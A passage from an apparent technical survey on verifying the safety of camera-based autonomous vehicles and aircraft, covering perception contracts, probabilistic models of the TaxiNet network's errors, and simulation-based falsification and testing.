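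Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, solved the same problem by requiring the car to move towards the centre only when it is far enough away. Within each region of states, they also replaced the centre and radius with a decision tree, which compares combinations of the true and estimated values with thresholds. A learning algorithm proposes a tree that accepts all the estimates seen in the data. A verifier then checks whether any accepted estimate could break the safety invariant and, if so, returns an example for the algorithm to learn from. They found that the resulting contracts generalised well to images from later runs of two simulated vehicles, one on a road and one between rows of crops.

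Because a contract refers only to true and estimated states, checking a test drive against it can provide more evidence than the drive's outcome alone. Suppose a car stays in its lane at 30 kilometres per hour. If its estimates also satisfied a contract proved for speeds up to 60, the same estimates would have been safe at 60. Astorga's group extends this reasoning from speed to wet roads, where it is less convincing. A contract can allow for skidding, but a wet road also looks different, so the network may give different estimates.

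### Finding the lighting in which a landing is safe

A contract may fail because the network performs badly in some conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses such failures to identify the conditions in which a system can operate safely. The paper studies a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, following a 3-degree slope that begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink as it approaches the runway.

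The analysis starts with a wide range of brightness levels and sun angles. It repeats these steps:

1. Sample images across the current range and fit a contract to the network's estimates.
2. Compute the reachable set for an aircraft that could receive any estimate in the contract.
3. If part of the reachable set lies outside the boxes, remove lighting conditions in which the network does badly, divide the starting states and try again.

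After 12 rounds, the method found a set of lighting conditions and a contract for which the whole reachable set stayed within the boxes. It had removed many of the darkest and brightest conditions, as well as a region close to normal brightness where glare from the sun hid the runway markings. With the sun at the same angle and less background light, the network worked well. Setting only a minimum and maximum brightness would not have excluded the glare region.

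Simulated landings mostly supported the result. All 30 landings in the approved conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions failed. For a wider set of starting positions, the method predicted that some would lead to failure, and all 30 simulations from those positions failed.

The contract itself held for only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. Li, Yang and their co-authors had aimed for at least 90% with 99.9% confidence, allowing a gap of 1 percentage point between the measured and true rates. For a gap ε and a probability δ of being wrong, the number of samples needed is

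n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²,

which gives about 34,500. They used 40,000. A gap of 0.1 points would take about 3.5 million samples. The formula also assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling, whereas the method fits the contract to the same samples, so the stated confidence is only approximate.

In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates satisfied the contract, which leaves an average of about 14 violations per landing. The proof does not apply to a landing with even one violation. One of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set, although it stayed within the boxes. A certifier could conclude from the simulations, but not from the proof, that the aircraft tolerates some violations. However, 30 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

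The same study includes a racing drone that flies through gates in varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive that the researchers lowered the conformance target to 70%, and 72.4% of the sampled estimates met the final contract. All 20 simulated flights in the approved conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 outside them failed. The method separated good conditions from bad ones, even though more than a quarter of the sampled estimates broke the contract that the proof depends on.

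*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the landing analysis from staying within limits to converging on the correct path. It uses a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. The contract must ensure that, for every estimate it permits, this number keeps falling until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of the path. The paper reports suitable contracts for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varied brightness and amounts of snow. Conformance again holds only with a stated probability.

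### Using a contract to correct the estimate

Engineers can also use a contract in reverse, to find the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate. This set is the contract's preimage. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) introduced a related method that predicts the possible error of each estimate so that the controller can compensate for it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, posted in September 2026, Miao, Darir and Mitra have the controller act as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous state in the preimage.

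In the lane-keeping example, suppose the network can be wrong by up to 0.8 metres, which is more than the 0.5 metres the car can tolerate. The car is at the right-hand edge, 1 metre from the centre, but the network reports 0.2 metres right. Without correction, the car moves back by only 0.04 metres, the wind pushes it right by 0.1 metres, and it leaves the lane. With correction, the system calculates that the car could be anywhere from 0.6 metres left to 1 metre right. It steers as if the car were 1 metre right, and the car ends up 0.9 metres right even in the worst wind. If the car had really been 0.6 metres left, the same command would have taken it no further than 0.9 metres left, which is also safe.

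The proof for this method requires that a command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. This fits braking, because braking hard enough to avoid a near obstacle also avoids a distant one. It fits steering less well, because moving 0.2 metres left suits a car at the right-hand edge but would take a car that is 0.9 metres left of centre out of the lane. The 0.2-metre move is therefore safe only if the preimage contains no position more than 0.7 metres left of centre.

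Miao's group tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, on a car that follows another vehicle along a lane. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and hit the other vehicle or left the lane in the remaining 45. The group deliberately chose extreme fog and rain, so this is not a typical failure rate.

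Correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, or 73%. The result depended strongly on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception, which suggests that more cautious driving alone doesn't explain why they had fewer crashes. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was at some point outside the computed preimage. On separate test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

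Miao and colleagues trained a second neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates to predict the preimage, rather than computing it from a proven contract. Their safety theorem holds if the predicted preimage always contains the true state, so the unproved assumption is now about the network that corrects the perception network, rather than the perception network itself.

### The premise that nobody has proved

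All these methods prove that the vehicle is safe if the estimates are good enough, and then test whether they are. The main objection is that this leaves the hardest part of the problem unproven. Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove conformance, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, likewise expect fully formal verification of perception to remain difficult for the foreseeable future.

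Mitra made a stronger claim to Nautilus for *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, saying the team had shown that it is possible to "prove numerically" that the uncertainty in a network's output lies within certain bounds. The published evidence supports a statistical bound for the sampled conditions, which does not give a certifier a proof about every image.

*VISION-SLS* (2026) designs a vehicle's path and its controller together, taking into account that perception is more accurate in some places than in others. It achieved 100% safety in a test with a small racing car, compared with 93% for an earlier method, but its guarantee also holds only if the assumed error bound is valid. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe contracts for learned components as a record of assumptions and expected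 behaviour. In their view, writing such a contract is not a guarantee.

Supporters reply that a contract at least gives testers the right target. An engineer needs one to judge whether an average error of 0.4 metres is good enough. As the roboticist Luca Carlone told Nautilus, "You don't need perfect perception." A contract also turns every labelled image into a test with a clear result, and a failure identifies a state in which the vehicle may be in danger. Astorga's group suggests collecting further evidence by driving in places with extra sensors that measure the true position, and by generating images designed to break the contract.

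This reply makes a persuasive case for using contracts during development, but a weaker one for certification, because tests cover only conditions like those sampled. Zheng and colleagues point to conformal prediction, a newer way to set error bounds for each state. It uses held-out data to choose a bound that will contain a new error with a chosen probability, provided the new data resemble the held-out data. Li, Yang and their co-authors likewise name distribution shift, a difference between the inputs sampled and those met in operation, as a limitation of their own contracts.

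A conformance rate is not a probability of safety, even without distribution shift. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it as one because their test images are spread evenly over positions and lighting conditions, whereas a real car spends most of its time near the lane centre. The rate also does not capture when errors occur, and consecutive errors are more dangerous than the same number spread out.

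## Measured error rates in probabilistic models

If a network's estimate falls outside the set that a perception contract permits, the safety proof no longer applies. A probabilistic model instead includes the network's errors at their measured frequencies and calculates how often the whole system fails. This gives a result even for a network like TaxiNet, which is wrong about a third of the time.

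### From a table of errors to a Markov chain

A probabilistic abstraction is a table that replaces both the camera and the network. For each true state, it gives the probability of each estimate. In their TaxiNet case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five cross-track bands and the aircraft's heading into three: left, roughly straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line) and right. They ran the network on Boeing's 11,108 labelled images and counted the estimates for each true heading:

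| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. When the aircraft points roughly straight, the network classifies its heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. It outputs "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. The network is correct much more often when the aircraft points left (0.957) than when it points right (0.516). The group thinks this difference may be due to the camera's position.

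Engineers can build this table just by running the network, and the table's size depends on the number of bands, not the number of parameters. The method therefore works for networks far too large for a verifier, and engineers don't have to describe the images mathematically.

The next step combines the table with the controller and the dynamics in a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. The probability of a move is the total probability of the estimates that would make the controller choose the command leading to it. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of reaching an error state within a given number of steps. Unlike a set of simulations, this calculation covers every path through the chain. The group's model checker, PRISM, took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

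The model checker also needs the requirement as a formula, and a small change in wording can alter the requirement's meaning. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended a NASA tool that translates structured English into such formulas. For example, an aircraft might be required to detect other traffic on the runway with probability at least 0.99. If the probability applies to the whole sentence "if there is traffic, the aircraft detects it", the sentence counts as true whenever there is no traffic. An aircraft that never detects traffic would then pass if traffic were present on only 1% of take-offs. The tool therefore applies the probability only to what must happen once the condition is met.

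### How the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway

In the published TaxiNet model, the aircraft starts in the centre band, pointing straight ahead. Because the network sometimes misjudges the position or heading, the controller steers straight with probability 0.61, left with probability 0.12 and right with probability 0.27.

An unnecessary right turn takes the aircraft into the next band to the right, pointing right, where the network's heading estimates are at their worst. The controller then wrongly goes straight with probability 0.199, which takes the aircraft into the outermost band. If it goes straight again, with probability 0.172, the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of this whole path is

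0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.0091.

The mirror-image path to the left has a probability of about 0.00006, roughly 160 times lower, although the controller treats both sides alike. The network's overall heading accuracy of 70% does not reflect this difference.

Adding up all the paths over three control steps gives the system's failure probabilities. The last column shows the effect of a guard, a check that rejects doubtful images:

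| Failure within three control steps | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Aircraft turns more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.76% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues present their results as graphs, so these values are calculated from their published tables and model. The probabilities rise with the number of steps. The group considers a short horizon sufficient because the system steers only from one waypoint to the next, but a full taxi route contains many such stretches.

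The simplified motion also affects the two failure probabilities. In the model, an aircraft that points right and turns right always exceeds 35 degrees, even if it was only 12 degrees off the line before the turn, which probably makes the second probability too high. The model also ignores sideways drift at small angles, which makes the first too low. Boeing was more interested in trends, such as whether a more accurate network would make the aircraft safer, than in exact values.

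### How precise the probabilities are

The value 0.675 is an estimate from 7,035 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.664 to 0.686. Other entries are based on fewer images. Only 629 images show the aircraft in the outermost band on the right and 398 on the left, although a mistake in these bands is the most likely to take it off the taxiway.

Păsăreanu's group used the tool FACT to calculate how this uncertainty affects the whole system. FACT treats every measured probability as an unknown and derives a formula for the system's failure probability in terms of them. It then computes a range for each unknown from the image counts, and finds the smallest and largest failure probabilities those ranges allow. For three control steps, at confidence levels from 95 to 99%, the intervals extended no higher than about 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. The guard narrowed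 the intervals. FACT could not finish analyzing longer runs within two hours.

These intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network classified none of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left as "right", but at 95% confidence the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14%. In the centre band, the error would make the aircraft turn further left and exceed 35 degrees immediately. FACT could include the unobserved errors in only one case, where they hardly changed the interval. The group suggests that proofs about the network could rule out such errors, but a proof covering every image taken from a left-pointing aircraft would again require a description of those images.

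### Rejecting doubtful images

The guard examines the values of neurons in the network's last few layers. To build it, the group used an algorithm to search a separate set of 5,554 images for patterns of neuron values that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern occurred in 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. If a new image matches one of the chosen patterns, the guard rejects it and the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system hands control to a fallback, such as the pilot.

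Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. The group made a new table from these images alone, in which heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and cross-track accuracy from 62% to 66%. These gains are modest, but both failure probabilities fell by more than half, partly because the guard removed many of the most dangerous mistakes. For example, when the aircraft points right, the probability that the network outputs "left" fell from 10.7% to 4.8%.

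In the model, each new image passes or fails independently of the previous ones, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. In fog, an image taken just after a rejected one would probably fail too.

A local robustness check on each new image could serve as a guard in the same way. A robust answer can still be wrong, but engineers can run the check on labelled images and measure the network's accuracy separately for those that pass and those that fail. Suppose 80% of images pass, and the network classifies 95% of these correctly but only 60% of the others. The Markov chain can then use an accuracy of 95% whenever the check passes, instead of the overall 88%.

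This gives local robustness a measured connection to the vehicle's safety, which a robustness proof alone does not provide. The connection holds only if passing the check still indicates accuracy as reliably as it did on the labelled images. The check must also be fast enough to run during operation. Păsăreanu's group could not use an existing check for TaxiNet, partly because the network outputs numbers instead of classes and uses neurons other than ReLUs.

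*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that uses such checks to design the controller itself. DeepDECS groups labelled test inputs by which checks they pass and makes an error table for each group. It then uses these tables to search for controllers that meet the system's requirements. The experiments use two checks, which give four groups. One check is local robustness, and the other is whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%.

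One DeepDECS example is a mobile robot that may meet another moving object while travelling between two locations. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to continue or wait. A controller might continue if a "no collision" prediction passes both checks, but wait if it fails them. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9. Among the controllers that meet this requirement, DeepDECS searches for those with the best trade-offs between avoiding collisions and finishing quickly.

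The network in this example has only five inputs, which describe the other object's relative position and motion, so checking its robustness takes far less computation than it would for a network that processes camera images. The resulting guarantee depends on the test data representing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

### One table for each lighting condition

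The original TaxiNet table combines all the lighting conditions in Boeing's data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the images into bright and dark. The network's heading accuracy was 91.25% for the bright images and 53.87% for the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the network estimated both position and heading correctly in 964 bright images and mistook the heading for "left" in 44. In dark images of the same situation, it was correct in 499 and made this mistake in 621.

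The group made a separate table for each condition and defined a scenario as a fixed number of steps in one condition. PRISM calculates a summary of each scenario in two parts. For every starting state, b gives the probability of failing during the scenario, and A gives the probabilities of ending in each of the non-error states. Two scenarios in a row then have the failure probability

b₁ + A₁b₂,

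because the system either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second. Once the summaries exist, engineers can combine them in any sequence without analysing the model again.

For example, suppose a system has two safe states. Starting from state 1, it fails during a scenario with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. Starting from state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. If it starts in state 1 and goes through the scenario twice, its failure probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

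Each TaxiNet scenario lasts 20 steps, and a failure means either leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The next table gives results for two scenarios in a row when the aircraft starts in the centre and pointing straight ahead at least 90% of the time:

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
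| One table for all images | 30.7% |

These are worst cases, which assume the remaining 10% of starts are in the most dangerous state. If the aircraft always starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, the failure probability for two bright scenarios is only about 0.9%.

The failure probability from the combined table does not describe a realistic trip, because the combined model in effect redraws the lighting as bright or dark at every step, whereas real lighting conditions usually last much longer. The resulting probability is ten times that for constant bright light and little more than half that for constant darkness.

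Designers often do not know in what order the conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule that works for any order. It requires a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states, and a number ε, such that two things are true whichever scenario comes next. The failure probability is at most ε, and φ holds again for the runs that survive. The probability of failing within k scenarios is then at most

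1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The condition φ plays the same role as an invariant. For bright scenarios alone, the rule holds with ε = 0.01, so ten of them have a failure probability of at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the group used ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten, too high to be useful. The true probability may be lower, because the rule assumes the worst permitted outcome every time.

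The group also studied a simulated model race car that uses lidar, treating each section of track as a scenario. From suitable starting states, the car can drive any number of straight sections without failing. Four right turns in a row have a worst-case failure probability of 6.9%, compared with 33.8% for four left turns. A designer could therefore allow only clockwise circuits until the network improves.

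Watson's group warns that the exact probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the vehicle models are so simplified. The rule also covers only conditions with a table. For TaxiNet, it applies to any sequence of bright and dark periods like those in the data, but not to snow if none of the images show it.

### When accuracy varies within a band

All these tables assume that the network's error rates are the same throughout a band. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that this can make a system appear safer than it is. Suppose a car's network detects an obstacle in 99% of images taken from 10 metres away, but in only 80% of those taken from 20 metres. If a single band covers this range, the measured detection rate might be about 90%. But a car approaching the obstacle enters the band at 20 metres,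 where the rate is 80% and early braking would help most. Collecting more images from the whole range would make the estimate of the average more precise, but wouldn't fix this problem.

Cleaveland's group replaces each probability in the table with an interval that allows for both problems. Confidence intervals account for the limited data. Logistic regression, which here fits a smooth curve to the detection rate, accounts for changes within a band. The model checker then uses the most dangerous values in the intervals. The group proves that, with high probability, the real system is at least as safe as calculated. They tested the method on automatic emergency braking, including a version with the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA driving simulator. Their models were conservative in these tests, while simpler ones were not.

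*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces a table of error rates with conformal error bounds that depend on the system's state. From these bounds it computes reachable sets that contain the state with high confidence, given random starting conditions and perception errors.

### Checking the model against a new environment

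An interval model can also help engineers decide whether old measurements still apply. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose three steps:

1. Use labelled data from the original environment to compute a confidence interval for each probability in the table.
2. Calculate the lowest probability of safety that any values within the intervals allow. Call this 1 − β.
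3. Collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its true error rates lie within the same intervals. Call this 1 − γ.

The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Here, β is the maximum probability that a run fails if the model is right, and γ measures uncertainty about whether the model fits the new environment.

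Suppose a network gives the right estimate for 180 of 200 images in one state. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 85 to 94%. If the network is right on 175 of 200 images in a new environment, and all accuracies were equally plausible beforehand, there is about an 82% chance that its true accuracy there lies within the interval. If it is right on only 160 (80%), the chance is about 2%, so the old safety calculation would have little bearing on the new environment.

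The first test used a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, based on noisy estimates of the target's position. The model guaranteed a success probability of at least 58%, and the agent succeeded in every test run in the original environment. The confidence that the model applied to four new datasets from that environment was between 65 and 78%. Ten changed environments added a constant error to the position estimates. In all ten, the confidence fell to zero, and the agent's success rate was between 2.5 and 50.5%.

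The method clearly detected these changes, but they were large. The constant error was at least 2.45 units, while the agent only had to get within 2 units of the target. The study excluded smaller errors because it was unclear whether they took the system outside the model, but a certifier would most need help with these borderline cases.

The reported confidence is also weaker than it appears. Peper and colleagues calculate a separate confidence for each state and report the median, but their theorem relies on the most conservative method, which uses the lowest value. With a median of 70%, nearly half the states could have lower confidence, possibly including those next to the barrier. The 95% confidence in the first step applies to one state at a time, but the proof requires the intervals for all 576 states to be correct simultaneously.

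The choice of bands also has a large effect. When the group halved the width of the squares that divide the space, from 1 unit to 0.5, the guaranteed success probability rose from 3.6% to 99.98%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which gives 69 to 84% for 0.5-unit squares.

The second test used camera images of a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The model guaranteed success with probability 99.91% from two starting states, but in both states, the car was already near the top and moving at almost full speed.

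### What a failure probability means when conditions change

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images captured in operation always follow the same distribution, and that the test images are independent samples from it. For the table to be valid, the test images for each true state must have the same mix of light, weather and surface conditions as the images captured in that state during operation. The proportion of test images from each state matters less, because the table's rates are calculated separately for each state.

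Distribution shift breaks the assumption that the test images match operating conditions, and collecting more images under the old conditions does not help. The confidence interval for TaxiNet's estimate of 0.675 extends only 1.1 percentage points either way, but the network's heading accuracy differs by 37 points between bright and dark images. An estimate can therefore be off by much more than the width of its confidence interval when operating conditions differ from the test conditions.

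A failure probability always refers to some population of trips. Suppose a share q of an airport's taxi trips take place in constant darkness and the rest in constant bright light. With Watson's values for two scenarios, the overall failure probability is

0.030 × (1 − q) + 0.551 × q.

The overall failure rate is 8.2% if a tenth of the trips are in the dark and 29% if half are. Moving flights from noon to the evening would raise this rate without any change to the aircraft or its network. For an aircraft about to taxi in the dark, the relevant rate is 55.1%, however rare such trips are.

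Păsăreanu's group describes its calculation as an "average-case" analysis for this reason. To make a claim about every permitted condition, a certifier would have to use the highest probability found under any of them instead of the average. If the operator restricted TaxiNet to bright light, the certifier could use the much lower bright-light probability, provided something reliably prevented the aircraft from taxiing in the dark.

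Separate tables help only with changes that engineers anticipated. They have to list the conditions and collect labelled images in each one, including images from near the edge of the taxiway. If a condition has no table, the model gives no failure probability for it, and using the value for another condition would be a guess. Real lighting also changes gradually, which Watson and colleagues leave to future work.

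Engineers can measure the network's errors again when the environment changes. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS so that, after an update to the network, the system quantifies the new network's errors and synthesises a new controller. This still requires labelled data from the new environment, and the new failure probability is unknown until those data exist.

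A distribution shift weakens a safety argument less when the argument does not depend on measured error rates. For example, the assumption monitor for TaxiNet keeps the modelled aircraft safe however often the network is wrong, so new lighting would change only how often the system aborts.

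## Simulation and whether network scores predict system failures

A probabilistic model replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates, but a simulator lets engineers test the network itself in a closed loop. The simulator draws the view from the vehicle's current position, passes the image to the network, applies the resulting command to a detailed model of the vehicle, and draws the view from the new position.

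### Searching for a failure

Falsification is a search for a simulated run in which the whole system breaks its safety property. The engineer chooses what can vary, such as the vehicle's starting position or the weather, and a search algorithm picks the scenes to simulate. Any failure it finds is a failure of the vehicle, not just a wrong output from the network.

The search is more efficient if each run produces a number instead of only a pass or a fail. For the requirement that a taxiing aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, this number is

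margin = 1.5 − greatest distance from the centre line during the run.

A run that strays 0.3 metres has a margin of 1.2, and one that strays 1.4 metres has a margin of 0.1. Both pass, but the 1.4-metre run came much closer to failing, so the algorithm can try similar scenes next. A negative margin means that the run failed. (Researchers call this margin the "robustness" of the requirement, but it has nothing to do with local robustness.)

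*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that automates such searches for systems with learned components. Engineers describe each scene with a few meaningful parameters, such as the time of day, instead of pixel values. The search then covers far fewer dimensions, and the failures it finds correspond to situations that could plausibly occur, such as a low sun.

### Searching only where the network's errors matter

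Many network errors have no effect on safety, so looking for all of them wastes time. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) first identifies where an error could change the outcome. Its main example is an emergency braking system that must not hit a stationary car. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect the car. The starting speed is at most 40 miles per hour, the starting distance is at most 60 metres, and each image is 1,000 by 600 pixels.

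The method has five steps:

1. Simulate the system with a perfect classifier and record which starting speeds and distances are safe.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the always-wrong one. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for images that the real classifier gets wrong at the distances in this region.
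5. Simulate the whole system with those images.

Outside the region of uncertainty, the vehicle either crashes even with perfect perception or stays safe even if the classifier always misses the car. Steps 1 and 2 involve only speeds and distances, so they need no images.

For step 4, the group described each image of a car on a desert road by the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tried 1,000 combinations on two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, and fitted a simpler function to the results to predict which other combinations would cause errors. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, possibly because its training data included too few such images.

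In the full simulation, some of AlexNet's errors caused collisions and others did not. A missed car led to a collision when the vehicle started 40 metres away at 25 miles per hour. When it started 45 metres away at the same speed, it came no closer to the car than about 7.7 metres. Inception-v3 missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the system uses only radar at that distance.

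Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could support a proof. If a verifier could show that the system is safe in some states even with an always-wrong classifier, engineers would need no evidence about the network in those states. In the study, however, they found the safe combinations by simulation, so there could be dangerous ones between those they tested. The proof would also require the always-wrong classifier to be the worst case. That is plausible here because missing a car only delays braking, but in other systems, switching between right and wrong answers might do more harm than always being wrong.

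### TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated runs

Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to test TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing initially gave the Berkeley researchers a network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they did not know where to expect weaknesses. They later trained their own copy with Boeing's settings and repeated the experiments. The numbers below come from the repeated experiments.

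Each run lasted 30 seconds. The runs varied in time of day (6 am to 6 pm), cloud type, amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course, and had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line.

TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. A real aircraft would rarely start so far off course, so these percentages don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in service.

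Plotting the margin against each parameter revealed several causes. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also failed about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the centre line and edge markings. The aircraft typically veered right off the runway there.

A third weakness, which was harder to explain, was that TaxiNet performed poorly from 2 to 3 pm with no clouds, although the runway was bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows turned off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This test is easy only in a simulator, because a real aircraft casts a shadow whenever the sun is out.

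To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, the group repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors caused all the failures.

### Retraining TaxiNet

The group then trained new versions of the network on new sets of images of the same size as the original ones:

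| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the range used in testing | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread more evenly over that range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on random scenes removed the dependence on time of day and cloud but did not fix the problem at the intersection. Adding more images of the intersection helped, but the aircraft still usually strayed several metres from the centre line there. The version trained with these extra images also did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

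VerifAI can find such weak spots automatically. Its cross-entropy sampler gradually shifts the choice of scenes towards those that cause failures. In about 1,200 runs, it learned to place 95% of starts between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway, around the intersection.

Training on more of the failures did not always help. Fremont's group continued training the version that had reached an 82% success rate, using 20% more images. Adding more random scenes raised the rate to 85%, adding scenes that the sampler had identified as likely failures left it at 82%, and adding only images of the intersection lowered it to 73%. Fixing one known failure can therefore create others, so engineers have to repeat the closed-loop tests after each retraining. The group considers even the best version, with a 14% failure rate, clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

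### Testing on recorded data

Closed-loop simulation is slow, so developers more often run a network on recorded images and compare its outputs with the correct answers or with what a human driver did. This offline, or open-loop, testing is quick and repeatable. But the network's outputs do not affect which image comes next, so an offline score is evidence about the vehicle only if it predicts what happens in the closed loop.

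Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested this with 45 networks that steer a car from camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it drive through a simulated town it had not seen in training. Among the better half of the networks, the average squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed. (This ignores the sign. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.)

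In one study, two networks had similar errors on recorded data, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most trips. The network that crashed usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One large mistake in a turn can cause a crash but hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

Adding recorded images from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to either side raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.77. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the front camera rarely records what the road looks like after a mistake. Images from the side cameras are closer to those views, so they test whether the network would steer back.

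Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared offline and online tests of networks that keep a car in its lane. They counted a safety violation when the simulated car strayed 1.5 metres or more from the lane centre. In their experiments, large offline errors always led to severe violations. But many violations occurred without any large offline error because small errors accumulated, so a good offline result was weak evidence of safety.

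Accumulating errors are only part of the explanation. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that offline scores often penalise a network for choosing a different but equally valid manoeuvre, and that recorded traffic does not react to the car. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller and the simulator, which offline tests leave out. Another survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), points out that offline tests cannot measure whether a car recovers from its mistakes.

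### Results from newer driving systems

The mismatch between network scores and driving performance persists in larger systems. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a driving network on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Two measures of how often the steering is substantially wrong had done relatively well in Codevilla's study, with correlations of about 0.65, but reached only 0.22 and 0.56 here. The newer study used harder routes and compared the measures with a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions.

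*DriveE2E* (2025) compared five driving systems. VAD had the smallest error on recorded data, but UniAD drove best in closed-loop tests. The system with the largest error on recorded data also drove worst.

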